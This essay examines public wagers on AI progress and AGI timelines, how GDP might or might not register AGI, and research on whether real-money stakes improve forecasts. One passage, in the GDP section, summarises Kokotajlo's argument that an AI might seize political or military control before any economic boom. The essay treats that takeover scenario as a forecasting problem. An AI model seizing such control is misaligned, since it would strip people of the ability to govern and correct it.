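Even if Manheim won, the result would be weak evidence about AGI. He wrote that his timelines were only part of his reasoning. He also expected President Trump's economic policies to do damage, and thought that a crash in AI shares could cause a recession. So he could win because AI took people's jobs or because it disappointed investors. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested distinguishing a wave of automation from an ordinary recession by checking whether unemployment and productivity rose together, but the bet has no such condition.

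AGI could also arrive without high unemployment. The forecaster Thomas Kwa, commenting on Grilo's post, said that for unemployment to be high, AI would have to replace so many workers that they couldn't find other jobs even in the economic upswing it created. He thought this was too much to expect by 2027, though 2029 "could be a different story". People who stop looking for work also don't count as unemployed.

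Manheim said the odds were close to fair by his own estimate and that he mostly wanted his views on record. Another commenter, Dan Keys, objected that eager bettors often accept odds with almost no expected profit, and that others learn more when both sides think they have a large advantage. Manheim and Grilo could have chosen different odds, since Manheim's median forecast for unemployment was above 6% and Grilo's was about 4%. Kwa thought 3 to 1 would have better reflected the midpoint between them.

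The two men had also not agreed on what to do if the government stopped publishing the rate or began measuring it differently. Manheim raised this after they had made the bet, and suggested that they find an arbiter or call off the bet if data collection stopped for political reasons. Grilo was willing to do so if they both agreed that the data had changed significantly.

Remmelt and Marcus (a trader and forecaster, not Gary Marcus) met in the comments on a different bet, about whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000. Remmelt wins if at least two of these happen: OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

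Remmelt has almost certainly lost. NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, more than twelve times the trigger, so he could win only if both AI companies fell below their limits. He had already cut his estimated chance of winning from a quarter to an eighth, below the one-sixth he needed to break even, because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving.

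The criteria were a poor match for Remmelt's prediction. He expected investors to pull out by 2029, but thought customers might well keep paying for their subscriptions. He first suggested measuring investment, but Marcus worried that interest rates or tariffs could affect it, so they compromised on revenue. Remmelt could therefore lose the bet in 2026 and still be right about investors. The result would be even weaker evidence about AGI, since both men expected AI to develop more gradually than the scenario *AI 2027* describes.

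### How AGI could arrive without a boom

The growth bets are closer to the dispute about AGI, because people who expect AGI soon often expect it to make the economy grow much faster. But a machine that can do most jobs doesn't raise output until people put it to work. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027 and, if so, a 25% chance that it will actually be doing half of them less than three years later. As one commenter pointed out, that makes only a 1 in 16 chance that AI will have replaced half of knowledge workers by 2030.

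The reader who challenged Alexander to bet at 3 to 1 wanted the bet to be on whether employment in those jobs would collapse by the end of 2027. Alexander could fully believe his forecast and still turn the bet down. One participant in the discussion said his job leading a software team was almost unrecognizable after 18 months of AI, while another, at a state agency, said nothing had changed.

Moll's side of the growth bet rests on this gap. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think the explosion in its abilities has already begun. Yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labor, but argue that such growth would require automation to spread quickly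 through the whole economy and consumers to keep spending heavily on what machines make. Firms would also have to invest and find buyers, AI would have to automate research, and cyberattacks would have to not destroy the gains.

The point about spending comes from how statisticians calculate growth. They average the growth of goods and services, giving more weight to those on which people spend more. If 40% of spending goes to things whose output grows 30% a year, and the rest grows 2%, total growth is 13.2%, just short of what MacAskill needs. If the automated goods then get so cheap that they account for only 20% of spending, growth falls to 7.6%, because a larger share of spending now goes to haircuts, land and other things that AI doesn't make cheaper.

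Even full automation might not prevent this. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) imagines an economy with one good, whose output grows 2% a year. A breakthrough automates production and makes a second good possible. For 14 years, productivity in making both goods rises 30% a year, but people already have enough of the first good, so they put all the extra effort into the second. By the end, they spend $66 of every $67 on the second good. Then progress on it stops, while output of the first starts to grow 100% a year. Because the first good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, measured growth is 1.5%, below the 2% before the breakthrough, although everyone is far better off.

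This example helps Moll less than it seems to, because the economy grows 30% a year for 14 years before it slows down, and MacAskill would win the bet in the first year. Growth would stay low throughout only if new goods that are hard to produce kept appearing and taking over people's spending. Trammell says this could happen but doesn't consider it a strong reason to expect slow growth. Jess Riedel replied that slow growth after AGI would imply something strange about what people want, since at least some of them would have ambitions that more production could serve. He suggested measuring other dramatic changes directly, for example through energy use. Barnett's earlier bet with Ted Sanders does this, since Barnett also wins if the world's energy consumption exceeds its previous peak by 30%.

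A more practical problem is that measured output depends on how statisticians classify services that AI makes cheaper. Suppose a family used to pay a lawyer $3,000 to draft a contract, and a company now sells them one drafted by AI for $3. If statisticians treat this as the same service at a lower price, real output doesn't fall. If they treat it as a new product, measured real output falls by almost $3,000, even though the family gets the same contract.

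The choice of method could also raise measured growth. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) quotes estimates by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that US production of AI, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. They say the national accounts were not designed to track this. If the government adopted a similar adjustment before 2034, measured growth could jump without any change in what AI was doing. The August terms provide an arbiter if the result is disputed or ambiguous, but they don't say whether a change of method would count.

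So far, AI mostly affects GDP through the building of data centers, and that effect is smaller than the amount spent on them. GDP counts only what a country produces, so a $10 billion data center containing $6 billion of imported equipment adds $4 billion. Econbrowser attributes AI investment's modest net contribution in the third quarter to imports.

For people worried about catastrophe, economic growth may come too late to be a useful signal. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that an AI could take political or military control before anyone had used it to rebuild the economy. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace most workers but might be worth the price as an adviser to a political faction. He compares this with European conquest. By 1700 Europeans dominated the oceans and ruled much of the Americas,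 but world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. AI may not follow the same order, and Kokotajlo says that growth could also come first, but the comparison shows that a bet on GDP can miss the event he cares about most.

### What losing would refute

The best reply to these objections is that many people are arguing about growth itself. Kokotajlo quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of "transformative AI" as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Moll and Imas quote Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15% growth a year and an Anthropic researcher's advice to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. By contrast, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026),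 economists and AI insiders still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground. GDP tests these forecasts directly, though the August bet wouldn't detect a boom of 12% a year. Tabarrok, writing on Marginal Revolution, called that bet a genuine and important disagreement. He didn't think either side was bullshitting, and said he would side with Moll.

How much a loss should count against someone's AI timeline depends on how quickly they expect growth to follow AGI. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. They put the chance of 15% growth by the end of 2033 at 30% if AGI arrives by then and 2% if it doesn't. This gives MacAskill's side a 16% chance of winning, so at 4 to 1 the forecaster should join Moll, despite their short timeline. If growth stays below 15% and they learn nothing else about AI, they should lower their probability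 that AGI arrived by the end of 2030 only from 50% to 42%.

Suppose another forecaster has the same timeline but is 90% sure that the boom would follow by 2033. They give MacAskill's side a 46% chance of winning and should be glad to join it. If they lose, they should lower their probability that AGI arrived by 2030 to 9%. They may be right if they then blame slow adoption, but they will still have been wrong about how fast AGI would change the economy. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen could make their bet more informative by stating now how soon they expect a boom to follow AGI.

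## What happened in the AI bets already settled?

Several bets on AI progress have ended since 2022. In most of them, the person who expected AI to improve slowly lost years before the deadline. All of them used benchmarks or mathematics papers as proxies for AGI, and AI passed some of these tests without the broader abilities that the losers had expected it to need.

### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a user of the forum LessWrong gave a better than 30% chance that the world was already in "crunch time", with three to seven years left before AI became extremely dangerous. The user urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu thought the claim far too strong, and responded by offering to bet that AI would reach at most one of seven milestones.

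Three of the milestones were benchmark scores: over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge; over 90% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems; and over 80% on competition-level programming problems from APPS. The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. The fifth was a training run that used $1 billion of hardware or an enormous amount of computation. The last two were a robot that could wash dishes and put them away about as fast as a person, and a self-driving Tesla that made less than one major mistake every 100,000 miles.

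A forum user called Tomás B. took the even-odds bet on 2026, with $500 on each side. Helm-Burger, who later offered to bet on Metaculus's definition of AGI, took the bet on 2030 and risked $1,500 to win $500. To break even on average, Tomás B. needed a 50% chance of two or more milestones being reached in time, and Helm-Burger needed a 75% chance.

Several readers complained that the offer didn't contradict the post it answered. One roughly agreed with the post and still wouldn't have taken the bet. The post's author had given only a little over a 30% chance, and for a different event. Even if crunch time made two of the milestones certain, someone who gave it a 30% chance should refuse even odds unless they thought the milestones had at least a 29% chance of being reached without it, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29 is about 0.5. For the 2030 bet, that minimum is 64%.

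Barnett replied that anyone who took near-term AGI seriously should give such modest milestones a probability much higher than 30%. He said he would be baffled if AGI could be imminent while AI still couldn't drive, wash dishes or solve word problems. But the post's author could imagine an AI becoming dangerous by being extremely good at writing software, while its grasp of the physical world stayed about the same as in 2022. In that scenario, only the MMLU and APPS milestones seemed likely.

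The readers were right about the odds. Barnett wrote that he would probably lose the 2030 bet and had taken it because a 25% chance of winning was enough to justify it, so the offer did not show that he expected AI to miss the milestones.

### How Barnett and Besiroglu lost

Within months, a Google model did far better on MATH than earlier models. Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a set of difficult competition questions, but when he downloaded the problems, he found that many were routine calculations. The previous record, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, which was already old and weak, so it was a poor guide to what newer models could do.

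By November 2022 he expected to lose, and he publicly reviewed each milestone. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, which multiplies it by 128 in three and a half years, and he hadn't checked where that would lead. On MMLU, guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed to 90% within a few years. Some programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. Most human drivers cover far more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so he had made the Tesla milestone easier than he intended. He defended only his prediction about the dishwashing robot.

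Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu followed on December 23. Neither had yet lost under the written terms, but Barnett thought only a technicality could keep him from losing. One of the winners took the money and reserved the right to give it back if AI progress unexpectedly stalled. Progress did not stall, and AI later met the benchmark and mathematics milestones. About three years after the offer, though, AI had still not met the robot and car milestones.

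One reader asked why so few people had accepted such generous terms when dozens or perhaps hundreds of LessWrong users claimed to have short timelines, and wondered whether those users believed what they said. Barnett gave a more charitable explanation, that few people had studied the benchmarks closely enough to see how weak they were. This is plausible, since he hadn't either. Believers also had the usual reasons to refuse, including a long wait for money they might have no use for.

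Barnett's timeline got shorter. In December 2022, *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022) gave a median of 2047 for AI that makes the world economy grow more than 30% in a year or has a comparable effect. The single most likely year was around 2035. In the comments on his bet, Barnett said his earlier median for AI that radically transforms human life had been about 2070.

Another reader thought Barnett should have gone much further, and asked whether he should now expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, since the bet was a test of the crunch-time claim and the doubters had lost. Barnett said no, because AI could do very well on exams long before it transformed society. The logic of the test supports him. Suppose two milestones are certain to be reached if the crunch-time claim is true, and have a 50% chance of both being reached if it is false. Someone who starts out 30% confident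 in the claim should rule it out if either milestone is missed, but should become only 46% confident if both are reached.

### Caplan's midterm

Barnett had changed sides by January 2023, when he challenged Caplan to bet on how well AI would do on Caplan's exams. Caplan had just given ChatGPT his fall 2022 midterm in labor economics. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, and Caplan was unimpressed. Barnett found this reaction strange, he wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, because ten years earlier AI could barely understand English. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared Caplan to someone who sees a horse play chess and complains that it wins only three games in ten.

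In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reasoned from base rates because he thought at least 95% of new technologies promise far too much and deliver far too little. The excitement about AI looked to him like mass hysteria. He and Barnett bet $500 each. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses and grade its answers as he would a student's. The AI gets one attempt at each exam, and Barnett wins if it earns an A or A- on at least five.

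Caplan is both a bettor and the examiner, so the terms let Barnett appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace an unfair exam with an earlier one. Barnett, the believer, paid first, unlike the believers in the prepaid bets on extinction, so Caplan has had the use of the $500 since 2023.

Three months after the D, a reader gave the same midterm to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, where an A started at 60. That would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He first suspected that the model had trained on his blog post containing the answers, but knowledgeable friends told him it hadn't. Barnett, who ran the exam separately and tried to copy Caplan's strict grading, gave it 66. GPT-4 still made some elementary mistakes, such as failing to apply basic supply and demand to a question about licensing car mechanics,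 for which Caplan gave it 3 out of 10.

Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him. He had expected a C in 2023, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam has an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As in six is 7 in 64, or 11%. It would be higher if the AI tended to do well on all the exams or on none. After a single retake, Caplan nearly reversed his forecast, putting his own chance of winning at only 10 to 15%. That implies the AI has about a 90% chance of an A on each exam, again assuming independence.

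He still refused to concede, because he might get lucky and inflation was reducing the real value of any repayment. In February 2025, the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave him a 7% chance. The bet formally remains open until 2029, and neither man appears to have announced a result.

According to Barnett, Caplan had won 24 bets in a row before this one. One reader warned that someone can build such a record by always betting that new technologies will disappoint, a method that is right 95% of the time but misses every technology that matters.

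### A paper for the *Annals*

Litt's bet with Besiroglu, made in March 2025, set a much higher bar than an undergraduate exam. Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, had been mocking on X the idea that AI would soon do everybody's job. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750 that by 2030 AI could write a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Besiroglu, who had earlier lost alongside Barnett when betting against fast progress, was now betting on it. Litt thought it quite likely that AI would contribute to such a paper by then, but quite unlikely that it would produce one on its own.

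Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms for traders on Manifold in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*. The AI has to do original research in number theory, without detailed guidance, for at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt decides whether the result is as good as the papers the journal published in 2025. Litt is also a bettor, so he could rule in his own favor, but he promised to side with Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear.

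In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Willison (2025) quoted Litt's warning against reading too much into the result. Contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt thought it was "obviously not" clear that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was on the horizon.

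Seven months later, Litt expected to lose. In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he wrote that he had misjudged even the models that already existed, let alone the next ones. He added that the error was clearer in the tone of his earlier comments than in their content, which had been cautious.

It is unclear exactly when Litt conceded. Be Giant's interview with him, published on August 10, 2026, dates the concession to the previous week, just after OpenAI announced ten results from its unreleased model Astra on August 1. But next to his answer about conceding, the interview embeds a post he made on X in early May, judging by its ID number, which encodes the time of posting. If that post was the concession, the August results can't have caused it. Either way, he conceded in 2026, more than three years early.

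Litt told Be Giant that AI hadn't yet met the terms, though he expected it to do so very soon. The August results came close in some respects. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each result as resolving a long-standing open problem or making substantial progress on one. According to an announcement Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in computing, which is 2% of what the bet allowed for one paper. But people worked with Astra to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and most of the problems were in fields such as group theory and combinatorics rather than number theory. OpenAI had also tried other major problems and failed to solve them.

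Litt found that the models that changed his mind did high-quality work in only a small part of what mathematicians do. He had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. The models could draw on far more of the literature than any person could, and this made up for skills they still lacked. A human with the same gaps would probably never have published in the *Annals*.

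Much of the bet's apparent importance had rested on Litt's assumption. One Manifold trader argued that if AI won, a technological singularity, meaning runaway AI progress, would be under way by 2030. The journal publishes about 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each a company could match its annual output for $4 million. For $400 million it could produce a hundred times as many, which the trader thought would be worth more than all human mathematics research in a year. The company could then do the same for AI research. This arithmetic works only if the AI can produce good papers on demand throughout mathematics, rather than solving some problems easily and others not at all.

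Litt wrote on Manifold in 2025 that the bet was a proxy for whether AI had an absolute advantage over top mathematicians. He wasn't sure how to settle it if AI could write great papers in only some parts of number theory, and he hoped the outcome would be clearer than that. The title of his Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, suggests that it may not become clear soon.

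He had also told traders that Besiroglu's side should win the bet if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis on its own before 2030. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Whether Claude did so "on its own" is debatable because Alpöge took part, but it is now hard to think that Litt gave up too early.

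### Olympiad gold

The Olympiad result also settled a wager between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky did. Christiano had put the probability that AI would win gold by the 2025 contest below 8%, and Yudkowsky had put it above 16%. Yudkowsky won the wager, which was for credit as a forecaster rather than money.

Yudkowsky didn't win much, because he hadn't said that gold was likely. If we treat the two limits as exact forecasts, he gave it a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. An observer who had thought them equally good judges should now favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If AI had failed, the observer should have favored Christiano by 0.92 to 0.84, which is barely better than even. Yudkowsky therefore stood to gain more credibility than he could lose, but he was more likely to lose a little.

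Their disagreement was partly about how hard the contest was. Barnett had borrowed Christiano's criteria for his own Olympiad milestone, but later came to think that Christiano had exaggerated the difficulty of winning gold, even though Christiano had attended the contest in 2008. Both men had overestimated how hard the questions would be for AI. Litt later said in an interview with Epoch AI that essentially every frontier model had won gold at the most recent Olympiad.

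### Marcus's offers to Musk

In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI smarter than any one human would probably exist around the end of 2025. Marcus proposed a bet against it, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stakes to $10 million. Marcus then asked Musk whether he would accept in an open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. In 2022 Marcus had offered to bet $100,000 against Musk's suggestion that AGI would arrive by 2029. Musk doesn't appear to have accepted either bet.

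By the end of 2025, there was no AI that most people would call smarter than any human. Even after Astra's results in August 2026, Mowshowitz wrote, "The consensus is no, this is not AGI." He respected the minority who thought it was, because AI had by then done much of what people once considered proof of AGI. In September 2026, Brockman and Huang declared that AGI had arrived, nine months after the end-of-2025 deadline in Musk's forecast.

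Marcus would probably have won, though he might have had trouble collecting. He didn't specify in his letter how to test whether an AI was smarter than every human, and Musk could have argued that the leading models already contained more knowledge than any one person has. Marcus didn't state odds either, but at even odds, someone who thought the event probable should have expected to profit. However, $10 million means little to Musk, and losing publicly to Marcus would have embarrassed him, so Musk's silence is only weak evidence that he didn't believe his own forecast.

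Musk based his forecast on the growth of hardware dedicated to AI, which he said was increasing by a factor of ten every year, if not faster, on a curve that looked "insane". Barnett lost his bet partly because he had ignored a similar trend. The trend was a good guide to how much companies would spend on a training run, and a fairly good guide to benchmark scores. But it gave Musk no sound basis for predicting when an AI would be smarter than any human, because nobody knew how much computing power that would take or whether computing power alone would be enough.

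So the doubters could be wrong about the tests and still right to reject the boldest dates. Over about two years, Barnett moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that transforms human life from 2070 to 2047. After these revisions, the two dates were still 22 years apart.

### Why believers win first

A list of settled AI bets makes believers look more accurate than they are, because in most of these bets only the believer can win before the deadline. Suppose people made 100 bets at the start of 2022, each on whether a different event would happen by the end of 2031, and half of the events happen, spread evenly over the ten years. By the end of 2026, believers will have won 25 bets and doubters none, although each side will eventually win 50.

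Early concessions make the imbalance worse. Without them, Litt's bet would have stayed open until March 2030 and the Helm-Burger bet until January 2030. A fairer count includes only predictions whose deadlines have passed. Among the cases here, those are the milestone bet for 2026, the Olympiad wager and Musk's forecast for the end of 2025. The doubters lost the first two and would probably have won the third if Musk had accepted the bet.

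Publicity also favors some bets over others. Be Giant interviewed Litt because he was a skeptic who had suddenly changed his mind about a high-profile bet. A mathematician who collected $250 in 2030 because AI had not met the bet's terms would attract less interest. Offers that nobody accepts tend to disappear from the record. Marcus's is an exception, mainly because the stake was large and the man he challenged is famous.

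The settled bets also involve very few people. Barnett and Besiroglu lost a bet together, then Barnett bet against Caplan and Besiroglu bet against Litt. All of them were willing to state a vague disagreement precisely and publish the result. We can't assume that skeptics who never bet would have done as badly or admitted it as quickly.

Selection makes the bets a poor guide to how often doubters are wrong, but it can't explain why these doubters were wrong by so much. Caplan, for example, expected AI to need three years to earn a B, and it earned an A in three months.

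### What changed the losers' minds

Barnett gave six reasons for his shorter timeline in *Updating my AI timelines*, and the bet wasn't one of them. The first was his experience with language models, especially ChatGPT, which convinced him that they could reason through many steps more reliably than he had thought. He stressed that ChatGPT's abilities weren't very new and that he had been ignorant of them. He had also built a forecasting model, which gave a median of 2037, and he now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20. Another reason was that almost everyone else, most of whom had no bet to lose, was moving to earlier dates.

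The bet played a smaller part in changing Barnett's forecast. After Google's result put his stake at risk, he examined the MATH problems and found he had misunderstood them. But he decided that the main lesson was about MATH rather than AI, and moved his median for AGI by only a few years. He made a larger change after using ChatGPT.

Barnett's experience also counts against Tabarrok's claim that people take more care when they may have to pay. He had publicly offered to stake up to $1,000 on seven milestones without looking at the MATH problems or extending the trend in computing power. He called himself careless. Losing seems to have made him more careful about betting. When an opponent proposed a second bet with a replacement for MATH, he declined because he didn't want to do the research a good replacement would require.

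One exam provided the evidence that mattered to Caplan. He had given ChatGPT the midterm before he made any bet, because Tabarrok had told him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. GPT-4 later answered the same questions under the same grading scale, which made the second result hard to dismiss. Caplan could have run that comparison without betting, although the publicity around the bet may have encouraged his reader to try it.

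Litt's case is the best evidence that a bet can at least make someone admit a mistake. His earlier statements were cautious enough that he could have defended most of them, and he wrote that the facts in his February essay weren't very different from what he had said before. But he had also given 3 to 1 odds against a specific event and no longer expected to win, and in the essay he explained why he had been wrong.

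Besiroglu wrote less about his change of view, but fifteen months after conceding a bet he had made as a doubter, he bet that AI would do research at the level of the *Annals*. He and Barnett had both changed sides. This is consistent with the idea that losing a bet sharpens judgment, but equally consistent with anyone who followed AI closely in those years changing their mind anyway.

In November 2026, one week before Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters without such bets still expected a proof in 2035, according to Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quoted. Litt considered his bet lost by then, but he also works in the field and had watched AI solve problems that interested him. To separate the effect of betting from that of expertise, researchers need to compare similar people who forecast the same events with and without money at risk, as some experiments on incentives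 have done.

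## Does staking money make forecasts more accurate?

The best evidence on whether staking money improves forecasts comes from football games, elections and world politics, where researchers can score hundreds of predictions within months. It suggests that money matters less than who makes the forecasts and how they are combined.

### Real money and play money

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared two websites where Americans traded contracts on National Football League games in the fall of 2003. Traders on TradeSports risked their own money, an average total of $7,530 per contract. NewsFutures gave its traders play money, though those with the most could use it to bid for a few real prizes each month. For each of 208 games, the researchers recorded the last price on each site before noon on game day.

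The two sites did about equally well. On average, TradeSports gave the losing team a 43.9% chance of winning and NewsFutures gave it 43.6%, a difference far too small to be significant. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 people, and after 14 weeks NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th. The two prices for a game differed by only 3.4 percentage points on average, so neither site could have been much more accurate than the other.

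Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggested that two effects had canceled out. Betting real money gives traders more reason to look for information, but it also lets rich traders move the price more than poor ones, even if they inherited their wealth. On a play-money site, traders can get rich only by predicting well, so those with the best records have the most influence.

They also warned that football might be a special case, because fans and journalists study the teams anyway and money adds little incentive. The traders had chosen their own sites, so the two groups may have differed in skill. The lead researcher was the chief executive of NewsFutures, which sold play-money markets to companies.

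Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), however, found in *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets* that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets for events outside sports. This fits the explanation that money helps most when people wouldn't otherwise do the research. It is hard to say which result applies better to AGI, because many of the people who forecast it already follow AI as closely as fans follow sports.

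### Rewarding honesty without a bet

The football contest didn't ask people to risk anything. It used a proper scoring rule closely related to the Brier score, so honesty paid best. If someone believes an event has probability p but states r, their expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which depends on how uncertain the event is. The other term, (r − p)², is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals p. Someone who is 60% sure but claims to be 90% sure adds 0.3², or 0.09, to their expected penalty.

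The contest awarded 100 points minus 400 times the square of the probability a forecaster gave the losing team. A forecast of 60% earned 36 points if it was right and lost 44 if it was wrong, while a forecast of 90% earned 96 or lost 224. Someone who was 60% sure would gain 4 points on average by saying so, and lose 32 on average by saying 90%.

A poorly chosen scoring formula can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, someone who was 60% sure would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% but only 0.40 for claiming to be certain.

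Proper scoring rules have weaknesses too. Contestants who care only about finishing first may exaggerate, because an honest forecast rarely beats 1,900 others without some luck. The rules also barely penalize small misreports. A forecaster who thinks AGI has a 2% chance of arriving by some date, but says 10% to seem open-minded, adds only 0.0064 to their expected penalty.

### Markets against scored forecasts

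*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) used a stronger design, randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to different ways of forecasting 261 events in world politics. Some traded in a prediction market that ranked them by earnings. Others stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and the organizers ranked them by Brier score. The experiment ran for two ten-month seasons, teams had up to 15 members, and the researchers left out superforecasters (Penn Today, *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*).

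The market was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for systematic over- or underconfidence. The teams' advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time.

The experiment compared trading with scoring. It did not test the effect of staking money, because people in every group were competing for rank. Still, if facing an opponent in a market made people think much more carefully, the market forecasts should have been much more accurate than the scored ones.

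Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, repeated the comparison using a market with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. This market and the team forecasts were statistically tied in accuracy. In a separate randomized test with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, the researchers had found this type of market more accurate than one where traders must wait for each other's offers, especially when few people were trading.

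The choice of forecasters made a much bigger difference. Small groups of the top 2% of forecasters from earlier seasons beat groups of ordinary forecasters three times as large, both in the market and in teams. This suggests that someone who wants a better forecast should look for people with good records before asking anyone to bet.

### Paying for correct answers

Money may do more to change what people say than what they know. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) examines how supporters of American parties answer factual questions. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. To find out whether people believed these answers or were just cheering for their side, the researchers offered payments for correct answers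 and for admitting "don't know". The payments narrowed the gap between the parties.

Suppose a survey pays $1 for a correct answer and 40 cents for "don't know". Someone who gives their party's answer while privately thinking it has a 20% chance of being right expects to earn 20 cents, but would get 40 cents by saying "don't know". Anyone more than 40% sure of another answer expects to earn even more by giving it. Without the payment for "don't know", people who have no idea would still have to guess, and might as well guess in their party's favor.

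People answering a survey have little time to research the deficit, so the payments probably made them more honest rather than better informed. This supports the claim that bets reveal beliefs, but not that betting improves them. People also take sides on AGI, and small payments might bring the public statements of enthusiasts and skeptics closer together. But a survey can pay immediately for a correct answer about the 1990s, while nobody can pay for a correct answer about AGI in 2035 until then.

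### The traders who set the price

Elections offer a test with much larger sums. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied Kalshi, where people traded $338 million of election contracts in the month before the 2024 US election. In the presidential race, Kalshi and three other betting markets had average Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, where lower is better. Three forecasting models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219. Crane and Strumpf conclude that financial incentives made the prices accurate, even though 86% of Kalshi's election traders were men and half were under 30.

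However, the scores for the presidential race come from a single outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whoever wins. A steady price of 59% for Donald Trump scores about 0.17 because he won, but would have scored 0.35 if Kamala Harris had won. Kalshi also did better than the models in all seven battleground states, but these results aren't independent, because a candidate who beats the polls in one state tends to beat them in others. In 24 races for the House of Representatives, where people had traded less than $250,000 in total, Kalshi scored 0.241, which was worse than the 0.192 scored by the polling website FiveThirtyEight.

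Clinton and Huang's study of the same election cycle ranked the markets differently. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports that they examined more than 2,500 markets and found PredictIt, which had low betting limits, the most accurate. Kalshi was right 78% of the time and Polymarket, which had by far the most trading, 67%. But this measure counts only whether a market favored the correct outcome, so a price of 51 cents gets as much credit as one of 95. The platforms may also have listed questions of different difficulty. The two studies leave it unclear whether larger stakes make prices more accurate.

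Everyone on Kalshi risked real money, but Crane and Strumpf found that people who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Harris and had the lowest returns. Those who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume, put 64% of their money on Trump and had the highest returns. Casual traders also leaned slightly toward the party popular where they lived, while the positions of those with over 100 trades were unrelated to local politics.

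One election can't prove that the casual traders were wrong to favor Harris. But the pattern suggests that real money makes a price more accurate mainly by attracting skilled traders and letting them outweigh everyone else. It doesn't seem to remove the bias of a person who makes one bet. A private wager on AGI between two people has no professionals to correct it, so even very accurate real-money markets would give little reason to expect the bettors' own forecasts to improve.

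### From football to AGI

These studies could measure accuracy because the forecasters made many predictions and soon learned the results. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts as a basic weakness of AGI forecasting. Someone who made ten-year bets on AGI one after another would settle four in a 40-year career, about a quarter of what a football forecaster settles in a weekend. The number could be lower, because the bets would end once AGI arrived.

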